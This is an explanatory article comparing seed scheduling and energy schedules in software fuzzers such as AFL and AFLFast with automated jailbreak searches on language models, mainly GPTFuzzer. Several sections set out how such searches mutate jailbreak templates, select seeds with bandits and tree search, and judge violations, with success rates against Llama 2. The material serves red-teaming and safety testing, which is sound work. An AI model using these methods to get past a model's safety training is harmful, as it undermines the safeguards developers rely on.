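# Seed scheduling and coverage from software fuzzing, applied to the search for attacks on language models

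## How a fuzzer works, and what changes when the target is a language model

Fuzzing is an automated way of testing software. A tool called a fuzzer runs a program on a very large number of altered inputs and checks for failures such as crashes. The name dates from 1990, when Barton Miller and colleagues used "fuzz" for a program that fed streams of random characters to other programs. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) reports that Adobe, Cisco, Google and Microsoft have since made fuzzing part of how they develop software. They want to find flaws before attackers, who also use fuzzing.

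Since 2023, researchers have applied the same method to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The input is now a prompt, and the failure is a response that breaks the developer's safety rules. These attack searches reuse most of the software fuzzer's loop, but they mostly lack coverage, a record of which parts of the program the tests have run so far. Modern fuzzers get much of their power from this record.

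### One turn of the loop

Much of the research builds on American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a fuzzer for compiled programs, or on its successor AFL++. Both follow a loop that Pham, Böhme and colleagues (2018), in *Smart Greybox Fuzzing*, set out in a dozen lines. The tester supplies a few ordinary inputs to begin with, for instance some valid audio files if the program is a media player. An input that the fuzzer holds for further mutation is a seed, and all the seeds together form the seed pool. One turn then goes like this:

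1. The fuzzer chooses a seed from the pool (seed selection).
2. It sets the seed's energy, which is the number of mutants it will make from that seed. AFL gives more energy to seeds that are small and run quickly; testers call such a rule a power schedule.
3. It makes a mutant by changing the seed at random, for example by flipping a bit or deleting a stretch of bytes.
4. It runs the program on the mutant.
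5. It checks for failure. A crash is easy to detect, because the operating system reports it. AFL++ also sets a time limit and, as a University of Wisconsin course text explains, treats a run that exceeds the limit as a hang. Failing inputs go into a separate store for the developers.
6. It records the run's coverage.
7. It applies an admission rule. A mutant that reached something new joins the seed pool, and the fuzzer discards the rest.

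Steps 3 to 7 repeat until the energy runs out, and then the fuzzer picks another seed. Most jobs should run for days or weeks, according to the AFL++ documentation page *Afl Fuzz Approach*. The mutations are more or less blind, so any direction in the search comes from choosing what to keep and what to mutate next.

### Edge coverage and stepping stones

AFL measures coverage in edges, which are steps from one block of code to the next. At every branch point, it inserts a few instructions that add one to a counter for the pair "previous block, current block". AFL++'s *Technical Details* explains that counting pairs distinguishes a run through blocks A, B, C, D, E from a run through A, B, D, C, E, which visits the same blocks by different edges. It adds that security flaws more often come from a wrong transition than from merely reaching a new block. AFL also keeps a rough tally of how often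 each edge runs, so a block that runs twice instead of once counts as new behaviour, but a loop that runs 48 times instead of 47 does not.

A toy program shows why this helps. It reads a short text and checks whether the first character is "b". If not, it ends. If so, it checks whether the second character is "a", and crashes if it is. Suppose the only seed is "go". Mutants such as "xo" and "gp" fail the first check and take the same edge as the seed, so the fuzzer discards them. Eventually it produces "bo", which fails the second check and doesn't crash the program. But "bo" is the first input to take the edge from the first check to the second, so the fuzzer keeps it. The fuzzer then only has to change the second character to "a" to cause the crash.

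The input "bo" doesn't trigger the bug, but keeping it as a stepping stone greatly reduces the number of runs needed, even in this small example. A character stored as one byte has 256 possible values, so a blind guess at both characters succeeds once in 65,536 tries. If a fuzzer instead makes each mutant by replacing one randomly chosen character with a random value, each mutant of "go" has a 1 in 512 chance of passing the first condition, and each mutant of "bo" has a 1 in 512 chance of being "ba". The fuzzer therefore needs about a thousand runs on average, provided it mutates only "bo" once it has found it.

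With four conditions instead of two, a blind guess has to hit one combination out of about 4.3 billion, according to SWEN90006's course notes, *Code Coverage-Guided Fuzzing*. The Fuzzing Book's *Greybox Fuzzing* runs such a program, which crashes on "bad!", with 30,000 inputs from each of two fuzzers that start from "good". The fuzzer without coverage feedback got past only the first condition, while the one with feedback got past three. The second fuzzer's final pool held "good", "bo", "baof" and "bad4u", the last of which is one character away from causing the crash.

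In the AFL developers' test on the Unix tool GNU patch, blind fuzzing from a dummy text file reached 265 edges. Keeping inputs that reached new edges raised this to 2,070, and also counting how often each edge ran raised it to 2,597. The gap was much narrower in a second experiment that began with a valid patch file and used only simple sequential mutations. Blind fuzzing reached 1,409 edges there, and the full AFL method reached 2,040. Good seeds seem to provide some of the benefit that otherwise comes from coverage feedback, although the two experiments also differed in their mutations.

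### Black, grey and white boxes

Testers classify fuzzers by how much of the program they can observe. A black-box fuzzer has only inputs and outputs, so in the toy program it would detect only that "bo" did not cause a crash. A white-box fuzzer analyses the program's logic, typically by symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown and solves for values that lead down a chosen path. It could derive "ba" from the two conditions without guessing, but the analysis is slow on a large program. A grey-box fuzzer, such as AFL, collects partial information while the program runs, usually coverage. This information is imprecise but quick to collect, so the fuzzer can test more inputs. The information need not come from the program itself. *Stateful Embedded Fuzzing with Peripheral-Accurate SystemC Virtual Prototypes* (2026) notes that when a program runs inside a simulator, the simulator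 usually records the coverage. Manès and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between the categories are blurry and that they classified some fuzzers by judgement.

These terms change meaning slightly when the target is a language model. A black-box tester sends prompts and reads responses, as any customer can. "White-box" usually means that the tester has the model's parameters and can read its activations, the numbers that units inside the network produce for a given input. *NeuronFuzz* (Xu, Roslan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term this way. By the software testers' definition, a fuzzer that only reads some activations as feedback, without analysing the logic behind them, would be closer to grey-box.

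### What counts as a failure

Manès and colleagues define fuzz testing as the use of fuzzing to find out whether a program violates a security policy. For early fuzzers, the policy was that the program must not crash. The definition also fits language models fairly well. A developer's safety policy sets rules about what the model should refuse to produce, such as practical help with a violent crime, and a response that breaks those rules is a violation. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, but some prompts, called jailbreaks, can get around that training.

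Developers search for jailbreaks before release because anyone with access can do the same afterwards, and because they can use what they find to train the model further. One search is not enough. *LLM-Fuzzer* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows a jailbreak template that worked on one version of GPT-3.5 and failed on the next. An earlier version of the same work, *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), reports that an addition to the template made it work again on the newer model. Training against known prompts leaves similar prompts untested, and people cannot write new variants by hand for every upgrade, so a program that generates them automatically is appealing.

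### The language model beside the program

Mutation is the part of the loop that most obviously needs adjusting for a language model, because random changes to the characters of a sentence soon turn it into gibberish. Software testers have the same problem with structured files. Pham and colleagues point out that random bit changes to an audio file mostly produce a file that the program rejects before it does anything interesting. Attack searches usually avoid this by having a second language model reword the seed, which keeps the mutants readable but requires an extra model call for each one.

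**A language model's responses vary between runs.** Most programs do the same thing each time they get the same input. AFL++ measures this with a "stability" score, which is 100% for most targets. According to its documentation, if the score falls far enough, the fuzzer has trouble telling which effects a mutation actually caused.

A language model is an unstable target by design because it produces text by repeatedly drawing the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each under different sampling settings. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the requests received a different verdict in at least one run, such as partial help when most runs produced a refusal. Requests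 for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, which suggests that verdicts vary most where the rule is vague.

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token, does not fully fix this. Larsen still found that 5 to 12% of requests changed verdict, partly because of noise in the judging. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the variation in the text to the server, which processes many users' requests in batches. The size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and that order affects the rounding. One prompt, run 1,000 times at temperature zero on a large open model, produced 80 different texts. With software that kept the order of additions fixed, all 1,000 were identical, but a tester who rents access to someone else's model cannot make that change.

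Because a language model can respond differently to the same request, some of a fuzzer's successes are luck. If a request has probability *p* of producing a violation on each independent try, the chance of at least one violation in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the example of *p* = 1%, where at least one of 90 tries succeeds about 60% of the time. They also sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023, 100 times each without any attack, and a judge model found at least one violation for half of the requests. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) also reports more violations found with more samples, with much of the increase coming from the first few extra samples.

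A fuzzer that tries a hundred useless mutants may well record a success by chance. It then adds that mutant to the pool and assigns energy to it. It may also discard a good mutant after one chance refusal. Running every mutant several times would help, but each repetition uses up calls to the model.

**A judge replaces the crash.** An operating system can report a crash, but a judge has to read a model's response and decide whether it broke a safety policy. The judge may be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model with written instructions. Different judges can disagree widely. In the experiment with 100 repetitions, the judge model counted violations for 50% of the requests, while a check for refusal phrases counted them for 100%. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) points out that a judge model can also give the same response different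 verdicts on different occasions. In many attack searches, the judge controls the admission rule as well as the final count, so its mistakes also affect the direction of the search.

**Each run takes far longer.** A sample session in the AFL++ documentation shows 27.4 million runs in about eight and a half hours, or nearly 900 a second. A language model has to run its whole network again for every token it writes. In a speed test by Thinking Machines, one graphics processor with an 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 responses of about 100 tokens, or 38 a second. At that rate the AFL++ session would last eight days, even with short answers from a small model and without counting the time a judge needs to read them. Blind mutation works for AFL because it tries so many mutants. An attack search has a query budget, a fixed number of calls to the target model, so it has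 to get more out of each call.

**Branch coverage adds little to what a fuzzer learns from each call to a neural network.** *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018), an early attempt to fuzz neural networks, explains why. A neural network is, at its simplest, a series of matrix multiplications with simple operations on the individual numbers in between. The software that does this has branches, but many depend on the size of the matrices, which the network's design fixes, and hardly at all on the values inside them. So different inputs often run the same lines of code and take the same branches, yet produce very different outputs.

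A language model processes a request for a recipe and a jailbreak through the same layers in the same order. A longer prompt or response takes more passes, which AFL's tally would register, but length is a poor guide to safety. Some models route each token through a few of many sub-networks, so the computation varies slightly between prompts. Even so, AFL's edge map would be nearly full after the first few prompts. Hardly any later prompt would be added to the pool for reaching a new edge, and none would fill the role of "bo".

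In GPTFuzzer, Yu and colleagues use a simpler admission rule, keeping a mutant only if the judge records a violation. In the toy program, this rule would discard "bo". It is more useful for language models, because a template that works with one request can work with others, so an easy success may lead to a harder one. But on a well-defended model nearly every mutant ends in a refusal, and Xu and colleagues stress that the judge can't tell refusals apart. A mutant that came close to breaking the model's defences gets the same mark as one that had no effect on them. Peach, a software fuzzer that uses knowledge of file formats, had a similar problem. In tests by Pham and colleagues it did much worse than plain AFL, which has no information about formats, because Peach did not build on the interesting files it had generated, though keeping every file would have been impractical too.

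Attack searches may lose less from the lack of coverage feedback than software fuzzers would. They often start from human-written prompts that once worked, and in the GNU patch tests coverage gave a smaller advantage when the session began with a valid file. Even so, a search that gets no information from refusals wastes most of its expensive queries on a strong model. A substitute for coverage would have to pick out, among runs that all ended in refusal, the few in which something new happened. It would need to vary more than branches, which barely differ from prompt to prompt, but less than the exact wording of responses, which often differs only because of sampling.

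## Seed selection: which input to mutate next

A fuzzer's seed pool soon holds more inputs than the fuzzer can mutate thoroughly. On most programs AFL's pool grows to between 1,000 and 10,000 seeds, according to AFL++'s technical notes, and most of the mutants it makes from them produce nothing new. How much the fuzzer finds in a given time therefore depends partly on which seeds it picks.

### AFL's queue

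AFL keeps its seeds in a queue and adds new ones at the end. The fuzzer works through the queue from front to back and then starts again, but it favors some seeds over others. For every edge in the coverage map, AFL records the seed that reaches it with the lowest score, which the source code quoted in *AFL Internals* defines as running time multiplied by file length.

The slides of *Dissecting American Fuzzy Lop* (2022) describe how AFL then picks a small set of these winners. It takes the first edge that the set does not yet cover, adds that edge's winner, marks every edge the winner reaches as covered, and repeats until all edges are covered. The seeds in this set are "favoured". While any favoured seed has yet to be mutated, AFL skips the other seeds 99% of the time.

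Suppose execution time multiplied by file size is 200 for seed X, 300 for seed Y and 600 for seed Z. X reaches edges 1 and 2, Y reaches edges 2, 3 and 4, and Z reaches all four. AFL picks the seed with the lowest product for each edge, so it favours X for edges 1 and 2 and Y for edges 3 and 4. It doesn't favour Z, even though Z alone covers every edge.

This procedure limits the number of favoured seeds to the number of edges, however many seeds the fuzzer collects. But it ignores the results of a seed's earlier mutants, so a small, fast seed stays favoured even if thousands of its mutants have found nothing.

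### Selection as a bandit problem

Bandit algorithms use that record. They are named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler with a limited number of coins must divide them between trying new machines and playing the best one found so far, without knowing the different rates at which the machines pay out. For a fuzzer, each seed is a machine, and a mutant that reaches new code is a payout.

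A common solution is the upper confidence bound, or UCB. Each seed's score is its average reward plus a bonus for uncertainty, and the fuzzer picks the seed with the highest score. The bonus shrinks each time the fuzzer picks the seed, because more trials give a better estimate of its true average. The bonus also grows slowly with the total number of rounds, so the fuzzer eventually retries a seed that started badly.

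*Make out like a (Multi-Armed) Bandit* (Luo, Herrera and colleagues, 2024) describes T-Scheduler, a scheduler for AFL++ that uses another solution, Thompson sampling. It keeps two counts for each edge, *h* and *m*, both starting at 1. When a run through the edge finds something new, *h* goes up, and when it finds nothing new, *m* goes up. For each edge, the scheduler draws a random number from a Beta distribution with mean *h*/(*h* + *m*). The number is usually high for an edge with a good record and unpredictable for an edge with a short one.

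With these draws alone, the fuzzer would keep choosing the same few seeds. T-Scheduler therefore multiplies each by a second draw, with mean (*h* + *m*)/(*h*² + *h* + *m*), which is small for edges with many past rewards. For *h* = 10 and *m* = 2, the two means are 0.83 and 0.11, and their product is 0.09. For *h* = 2 and *m* = 10, they are 0.17 and 0.75, and the product is 0.125. The edge with fewer rewards therefore has the higher product on average. The fuzzer mutates the favoured seed of the edge with the highest product.

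T-Scheduler's measured gain over AFL++ is small. Luo and colleagues ran ten 72-hour trials on each program in a benchmark of known bugs. The best T-Scheduler variant found 477 bugs, summed over the trials, while AFL++ with its default schedule found 472. In a separate test of coverage, one of AFL++'s existing hand-made schedules came first or tied for first on 16 of 19 programs, and the best T-Scheduler variant did so on 13.

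### Family trees and maps of the program

A plain bandit treats seeds as unrelated, although most of them descend from other seeds in the pool. *Alphuzz* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses this ancestry. Its fuzzer, also known as AlphaFuzz, arranges the pool as a tree in which the initial seeds are children of an artificial root and every later seed is a child of the seed it came from. A mutant's run usually starts along the same path as its parent's before diverging, so seeds in the same family tend to explore the same region of the program.

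To choose a seed, Alphuzz starts at the root, moves to the child with the highest score, and continues until it reaches a leaf, which is a seed with no children. This is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. A child's score is

*q*/*n* + *k* √(ln *N* / *n*)

where *n* is the number of times the search has passed through the child, *N* is the same number for its parent, and *k* is a constant. The reward *q* counts the branches that this child and its descendants reach and that none of its siblings' families do. Whole families thus compete before individual seeds. One difficulty is that a search which always ends at a leaf can never pick a seed that already has offspring. Alphuzz solves this by hanging a copy of each such seed beneath it as an extra leaf.

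Over ten 24-hour runs on a set of 188 small programs with planted flaws, Alphuzz found 87 bugs and AFL found 83. On 18 real programs, Alphuzz found 53 and AFL found 35. EcoFuzz, an earlier fuzzer based on a bandit, found fewer than AFL on both sets (73 and 25), so a bandit doesn't always improve on a queue. Alphuzz's gain in coverage was less clear than its gain in bugs, since it reached significantly more code than AFL on only 7 of the 18 real programs.

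These rules all look back at what a seed has achieved. She, Shah and Jana (2022), in *Effective Seed Scheduling for Fuzzing with Graph Centrality Analysis*, look ahead instead. Their K-Scheduler uses the program's control-flow graph, a map of its blocks of code and the possible steps between them, to estimate how much unvisited code lies within reach of each seed. It removes the visited blocks from the map and connects each seed to the unvisited blocks that are one step away from its path. Each block then receives a score:

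score = base value + 0.5 × (sum of the scores of the blocks that directly follow it)

The factor of 0.5 applies again at every step, so distant code counts for less. The base value is normally 1, but it is lower for blocks that look hard to enter. If 70 of 100 mutants reached the branch just before block A and none entered the block, A's base value is 0.3.

In a small example from She and colleagues, block A has no blocks behind it, so its score is its base value, 0.3. Block B has a base value of 0.7 and two blocks behind it worth 1 each, so its score is 0.7 + 0.5 × (1 + 1) = 1.7. A seed next to A alone scores 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 1.15. A seed next to both A and B scores 1 + 0.5 × (0.3 + 1.7) = 2, so K-Scheduler picks it first.

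Dongdong She and colleagues tested K-Scheduler inside two fuzzers, on 12 programs for 24 hours. In LibFuzzer, it reached 26% more coverage than Entropic, a leading scheduler for that fuzzer, on a measure that also counts how often each edge runs. In AFL, it reached 4.2% more edge coverage than AFLFast, which they describe as the next-best scheduler, but their results show a smaller lead of 2.9% over AFL's default queue. K-Scheduler also had a second processor core for its analysis.

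They suggest that the gain is smaller in AFL because AFL cycles through its queue many times a day, so nearly every seed gets many turns however the scheduler ranks it. The one-hour results fit this explanation. K-Scheduler's lead was then 32% in LibFuzzer and 4.8% over AFL's default, both larger than after a full day. Seed selection seems to matter most when the fuzzer has too little time to try every seed, and an attack search with a few hundred queries is in that position throughout.

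In Luo and colleagues' tests, K-Scheduler found far fewer bugs than AFL++. But K-Scheduler ran on the older AFL and failed to build on two of the targets, so the result is weak evidence about the selection rule itself. Dongdong She and colleagues had warned for this reason against comparing schedulers across different fuzzers.

K-Scheduler would be the hardest of these methods to transfer to a language model, because it needs a map of places the tests have not yet reached, and a language model runs through the same layers for every prompt. The bandit and family-tree methods need only a reward and a record of which seed came from which. An attack search can also use a slow scheduler, because even an elaborate calculation takes little time compared with waiting for a language model's response.

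### GPTFuzzer's selection rules

GPTFuzzer, from 2023, applies both the bandit and the tree to jailbreaks. Its seeds are templates, reusable texts with a gap for a harmful question. In each round it picks a template, has ChatGPT rewrite it in one of five ways, fills the gap and sends the result to the target model. The judge, a small classifier that Yu and colleagues trained for this task, then marks whether the response is a violation. GPTFuzzer can try a template on one question or on many at once. The reward is the share of responses marked as violations, so with one question it is either 1 or 0.

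Its bandit is a version of UCB:

score = *r̄* + *c* √(2 ln *N* / (*n* + 1))

Here *r̄* is the seed's average reward, *n* is the number of times GPTFuzzer has picked it, *N* is the total number of rounds, and *c* sets the weight of the bonus. The "+ 1" makes the score high but finite for a seed that GPTFuzzer has never picked.

Yu and colleagues were concerned that this bandit would settle on the first template that worked and keep returning to it and its descendants. They therefore designed a tree search, which they call MCTS-Explore and which several later fuzzers reuse. One round goes as follows:

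1. The search starts at the root and moves to the child with the highest score. It uses the formula above, with *N* as the number of visits to the parent.
2. After each move, it stops with probability *p* and picks the seed it has reached. Otherwise it continues until it reaches a leaf. This early stopping does the same job as Alphuzz's extra leaves.
3. GPTFuzzer mutates the seed, queries the target model and obtains a reward.
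4. If the reward is above zero, it subtracts a penalty of *α* times the length of the path from the root, but never lets the result fall below a minimum, *β*.
5. It adds the result to the averages of all the seeds on the path. A reward of zero counts towards the averages too.

The 2024 version, LLM-Fuzzer, sets *p* and *α* to 0.1 and *β* to 0.2. Its score omits the constant *c* and the "+ 1".

### One selection worked by hand

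Suppose a search starts with two templates, A and B, and tries every mutant on 100 questions. A has had three turns. The first produced a mutant that worked on 60 questions, which joined the pool as A1, and the other two produced mutants that failed on all 100. B has had one turn, and its mutant also failed. A1 has not had a turn yet. After these four rounds, with *c* = 0.5, the plain bandit's scores are:

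| Seed | Turns so far | Average reward | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| A1 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The bandit picks A1. If A1's mutant also works on 60 questions, it joins the pool as A2, and the scores become 1.23 for A1, 0.90 for A2, 0.65 for A and 0.63 for B. B is now last. Every success in A's family adds a new seed that starts with a full bonus, so B competes with more and more seeds from that family.

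The search first chooses between A and B, because A1 sits below A in the tree. Without the penalty, A would still win by 0.62 to 0.59 after the same four rounds, and the search would then go on to A1 nine times out of ten. With the penalty, A's one success earned 0.6 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.4, because the path from the root to A has a length of 2. Averaged over three turns, this is 0.13, which lowers A's score to 0.55, so the search picks B with its score of 0.59.

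The penalty reduces the reward more for successes further down the tree, which makes it harder for one long line of descendants to dominate. Software fuzzers need such a penalty less, because once a seed's mutants have found all the code nearby, they get no more reward and the seed's average falls. GPTFuzzer rewards every violation, including the hundredth from nearly the same template, so the bandit tends to keep choosing seeds from a family that works.

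The minimum reward can give templates of very different quality the same score. With LLM-Fuzzer's settings, if a mutant of an initial seed works on 40 of 100 questions, it earns 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. If it works on only one, its reward would fall below zero, so the minimum raises it to 0.2 as well. On a well-defended model, where most successful templates work on only a few questions, the reward therefore does little to distinguish good templates from ones that barely work.

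This may not matter much in practice. Yu and colleagues found that performance was fairly stable for *α* from 0.1 to 0.5. At 0.5 the penalty is at least 1 on every path, so under the published rule every success earns exactly the minimum. If the results barely changed even then, the search probably relied on whether a mutant worked at all, and little on how many questions it worked on.

### How the selection rules compared

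The experiments used 77 human-written templates and 100 questions. The 2023 targets included Vicuna-7B, ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5) and Llama-2-7B-Chat. Developers have since replaced all three, so the success rates are out of date, but the ranking of the selection rules is still of interest.

Before any fuzzing, Yu and colleagues tried every template with every question. On average, 57 of the 77 templates worked for a given question on Vicuna and 22 on ChatGPT. The average on Llama 2 was below one, and 47 templates failed on every question. They compared the selection rules on Llama 2 because it was the only one of the three models that left much room for improvement.

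Each search had 50,000 queries. In the table below, "best template" is the share of the 100 questions on which the most successful template worked, and "best five" is the share on which at least one of the top five worked. The 2024 figures are averages of five runs and use a different set of 100 questions.

| Selection rule | Best template, 2023 | Best five, 2023 | Best template, 2024 | Best five, 2024 |
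|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37% | 55% | 34% | 56% |
| Round-robin | 29% | 59% | 29% | 57% |
| UCB bandit | 55% | 81% | 54% | 82% |
| Ordinary tree search | – | – | 50% | 78% |
| MCTS-Explore | 60% | 87% | 58% | 85% |

Most of the gain came from using the reward at all. Replacing random choice with the plain bandit raised the best template's success rate by about 20 percentage points, while replacing the bandit with MCTS-Explore added only 4 or 5 more. The second gain is not much larger than the variation between runs, since the standard deviation for MCTS-Explore was 3 points. Ordinary tree search, without early stopping or the penalty, did slightly worse than the bandit.

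Yu and colleagues explain the ranking by the shape of the family trees. The bandit's tree was very lopsided, with most of the growth in a few families, while MCTS-Explore's was more even. Too much concentration may well have hurt the bandit's results. But random and round-robin selection produced the most even trees and by far the worst results, so an even spread is of little use unless the search also favours seeds that work.

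Seed selection made a much larger difference in GPTFuzzer than in most of the software tests, and a likely reason is the small number of rounds. Each new template took 100 queries, one for every question, so 50,000 queries were enough for only 500 templates. Round-robin could give each of the 77 initial seeds about six turns at most, and fewer as new seeds joined. AFL goes through its whole queue many times a day, so a poor choice of seed matters less there.

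### What the admission rule throws away

GPTFuzzer adds a mutant to the pool only if it succeeds. This rule was lenient in the comparison above, where one violation in 100 responses was enough. In 2023, a search for templates that would work on several models used a stricter rule, which required a mutant to succeed at least once on each of the three targets. Under both rules, GPTFuzzer discards a mutant that fails on every question, even if it tries an approach that no other template in the pool has used.

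Experiments by Yu and colleagues suggest that some of these failures are worth keeping. For the 2024 comparison, they chose 100 questions on which all 77 human-written templates had failed. GPTFuzzer would have discarded every one of those templates if it had generated them itself. Yet the search that started from them produced five templates that together worked on 85% of the questions. In a similar test from 2023, a search that started from only the 47 templates that had failed on everything reached 93%, compared with 87% when it started from all 77. Yu and colleagues suggest that the failed templates still contain sound basic techniques, which mutation can strengthen.

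This isn't a reason for a fuzzer to keep all its failures. People had shared these templates online as jailbreaks, and many worked on other models. A typical failed mutant has no such history, and it may be a clumsy rewording of something that already worked badly. With only 500 turns available, a pool that admitted every failure would soon hold hundreds of seeds that never got a turn. The fuzzer can't pick out the promising failures from the judge's verdict, so it would need another way to do so.

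### Selection without rewards

When nearly every attempt fails, the choice of bandit or tree also matters less. In an extreme case from 2023, Yu and colleagues took 46 questions on which all 77 templates had failed against Llama 2 and ran a separate search for each question, stopping at the first success or after 500 queries.

In such a search, no seed receives a reward until the search is over. Every average stays at zero, so the UCB score consists of the bonus alone. The bonus is largest for the seed selected least often, so the bandit in effect selects seeds round-robin. MCTS-Explore, GPTFuzzer's selection algorithm, did the same in this experiment because no mutant joined the pool and the tree never grew a second level.

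It succeeded on 43 of the 46 questions anyway, after an average of 178 queries, or between two and three mutants per seed. The credit belongs to the mutations and the initial templates. The choice of initial templates had a large effect:

| Initial templates | Questions solved | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 43 of 46 | 178 |
| The five best on Llama 2 | 46 of 46 | 22 |
| The 47 that had failed on everything | 21 of 46 | 359 |

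The five best templates look extremely efficient, but Yu and colleagues had to send 7,700 queries to Llama 2 to find them. Sending that many is worthwhile if the tester will run many searches on the same model, but would make little sense for a single question.

Most targets fall between these extremes, with rewards too rare for the bandit to learn much from. If a tester divides 500 single-question queries among 77 seeds, each seed gets six or seven tries. A seed whose mutants succeed 1% of the time will show no success in about 94% of such searches, and a seed five times as good will still show none in about 70%. When the bandit compares two such seeds, usually neither has succeeded yet, and when one has, it may be the worse seed by chance.

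Trying each mutant on 100 questions helps, because a template with an independent 1% chance of success on each question succeeds at least once 63% of the time. But testing each mutant then takes 100 queries, and under LLM-Fuzzer's settings a mutant that succeeds once by luck gets the same reward as one that succeeds on 40 questions.

Software schedulers rarely face this problem because they don't rely on crashes for reward. T-Scheduler and Alphuzz both reward new coverage, which a fuzzer may find thousands of times in a session that produces only a few bugs. GPTFuzzer adopted their selection methods but rewards only successful attacks, the equivalent of crashes. That worked on Llama 2 because its templates and mutations succeeded regularly, but the bandit would have little to learn from against a model that refuses almost everything.

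## Energy: how many mutants each seed receives

A seed's energy is the number of mutants a fuzzer makes from it each time it picks that seed. The fuzzer may move on just before finding something new if it makes too few, and it repeats uninformative runs if it makes too many. AFL's original rule for setting energy wastes much of the fuzzer's time.

### AFL's schedule

*Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain* (Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury, 2017) describes how AFL calculates energy. A seed gets more energy if it runs quickly, reaches many edges and joined the pool late. AFL may also raise a seed's energy partway through a turn if the mutants are producing new coverage. But the number of turns a seed has already had barely affects its energy, so it gets about the same on its tenth turn as on its second. AFL often makes about 80,000 mutants in a turn, which takes about a minute, and the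 upper limit is roughly 160,000.

The right number depends on how hard the next discovery is. If each mutant of a seed has probability *p* of reaching a particular new path, the fuzzer needs 1/*p* mutants on average. (A path here is the whole set of edges that a run takes, with AFL's rough count for each.)

Böhme and colleagues use a program like the earlier one that crashes on "bad!". If each mutant replaces one of the four characters with a random value, matching each character takes 4 × 256 = 1,024 mutants on average, or 4,096 for all four. A fuzzer that makes 65,536 mutants from every seed makes 262,144 before it finds the crash, 64 times the average needed.

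### Why most mutants repeat the same few paths

AFL also divides its energy badly among seeds. To explain this, Böhme and colleagues model fuzzing as a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Each state is a path through the program. The probability of moving from path *i* to path *j* is the chance that a mutant of the seed for path *i* takes path *j*. Over a long run, the process spends a fixed share of its time on each path. For most programs, this share is very large for a few paths and tiny for the rest.

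A program that reads images might reject 90% of the files made by randomly changing a valid image. It might reject 99.999% of those made from an invalid image, because the random change would have to repair the file by accident. With an energy of 80,000, the valid image yields about 8,000 mutants that the program accepts, and the invalid one yields fewer than one on average. AFL still gives both images about the same energy if they are similar in speed and coverage. Invalid files also make up a growing share of the pool as the session goes on.

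Measurements on nm, a tool that lists the names in a compiled program, show the same imbalance. After AFL had run for ten minutes, 30% of the paths it had found had been taken by only one mutant each, and 10% by 1,000 to 100,000 mutants each.

### AFLFast's formula

AFLFast, the fuzzer that Böhme and colleagues built on AFL, starts each seed with little energy and raises it with every turn, but gives less to seeds on common paths:

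energy = min( (*α*/*β*) × 2^*s* / *f*, *M* )

Here *α* is the energy that AFL would have given the seed, *β* is a constant above 1 that scales it down, *s* is the number of earlier turns, *f* is the number of mutants so far that have taken the seed's path, and *M* is the upper limit. The count *f* includes mutants of other seeds, so AFLFast can detect a common path before it has mutated that path's own seed.

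Suppose *α*/*β* is 1,000 and *M* is 160,000. One seed is on a rare path that 10 mutants have taken, and another is on a common path that 50,000 have taken. If these counts stayed fixed, the formula would give:

| Earlier turns | Rare path | Common path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 20 |
| 12 | 160,000 (the limit) | 82 |

In practice the counts rise, because many of a seed's mutants take the same path as the seed. If half of them do, the rare seed's first 100 mutants raise *f* from 10 to 60, and the seed gets only 33 mutants on its second turn. It gets about 52, 78 and 113 on the next three. Energy then grows by a factor of about 1.4 per turn instead of 2, so the formula automatically slows the growth when a seed's mutants mostly repeat its path.

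Böhme and colleagues ran AFL and AFLFast on nm eight times each, for 24 hours per run. AFLFast found six security flaws about seven times faster than AFL on average, and found three more that AFL did not find in any run. AFLFast reached one of the flaws in 0.87 hours, while AFL took 12.18. In ten minutes, AFLFast discovered twice as many paths as AFL, using an average of 382 mutants per path compared with AFL's 1,288. Collaborators also tried both fuzzers on 150 programs from a US government hacking contest, where AFLFast exposed errors 19 times faster on average. In one run, AFLFast found seven errors that AFL missed, but it failed to find four that AFL found.

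The energy formula explains only part of AFLFast's improvement, because AFLFast also changes seed selection. It prefers seeds that have had few turns and whose paths are rare. With the same energy formula, adding these selection rules nearly doubled the number of distinct crashes after 24 hours. AFL also spends a great deal of energy on a new seed's first turn by systematically altering every byte. AFLFast postpones this stage.

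A comparison of six schedules is more useful for short campaigns. The schedule that gave every seed a low, constant energy found the most crashes early on, because it moved quickly from seed to seed, but after 24 hours only AFL's high constant schedule had done worse. AFLFast's exponential schedule had done best by then, narrowly ahead of a version that skips seeds on common paths. These two found 50% more distinct crashes than the low constant schedule and two others in which energy grew more slowly. Raising energy over time therefore helps in a long session, but most attack searches on language models are short. AFL++ now includes AFLFast's schedules.

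### Information, changing rewards and distance

AFLFast uses the rarity of a seed's own path as a guide to what its mutants will find. Entropic, which Böhme, Manès and Cha (2020) introduced in *Boosting Fuzzer Efficiency*, looks at the mutants directly. It treats fuzzing as a way of learning how a program behaves and measures how much each seed's mutants reveal, using Shannon's entropy:

entropy = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

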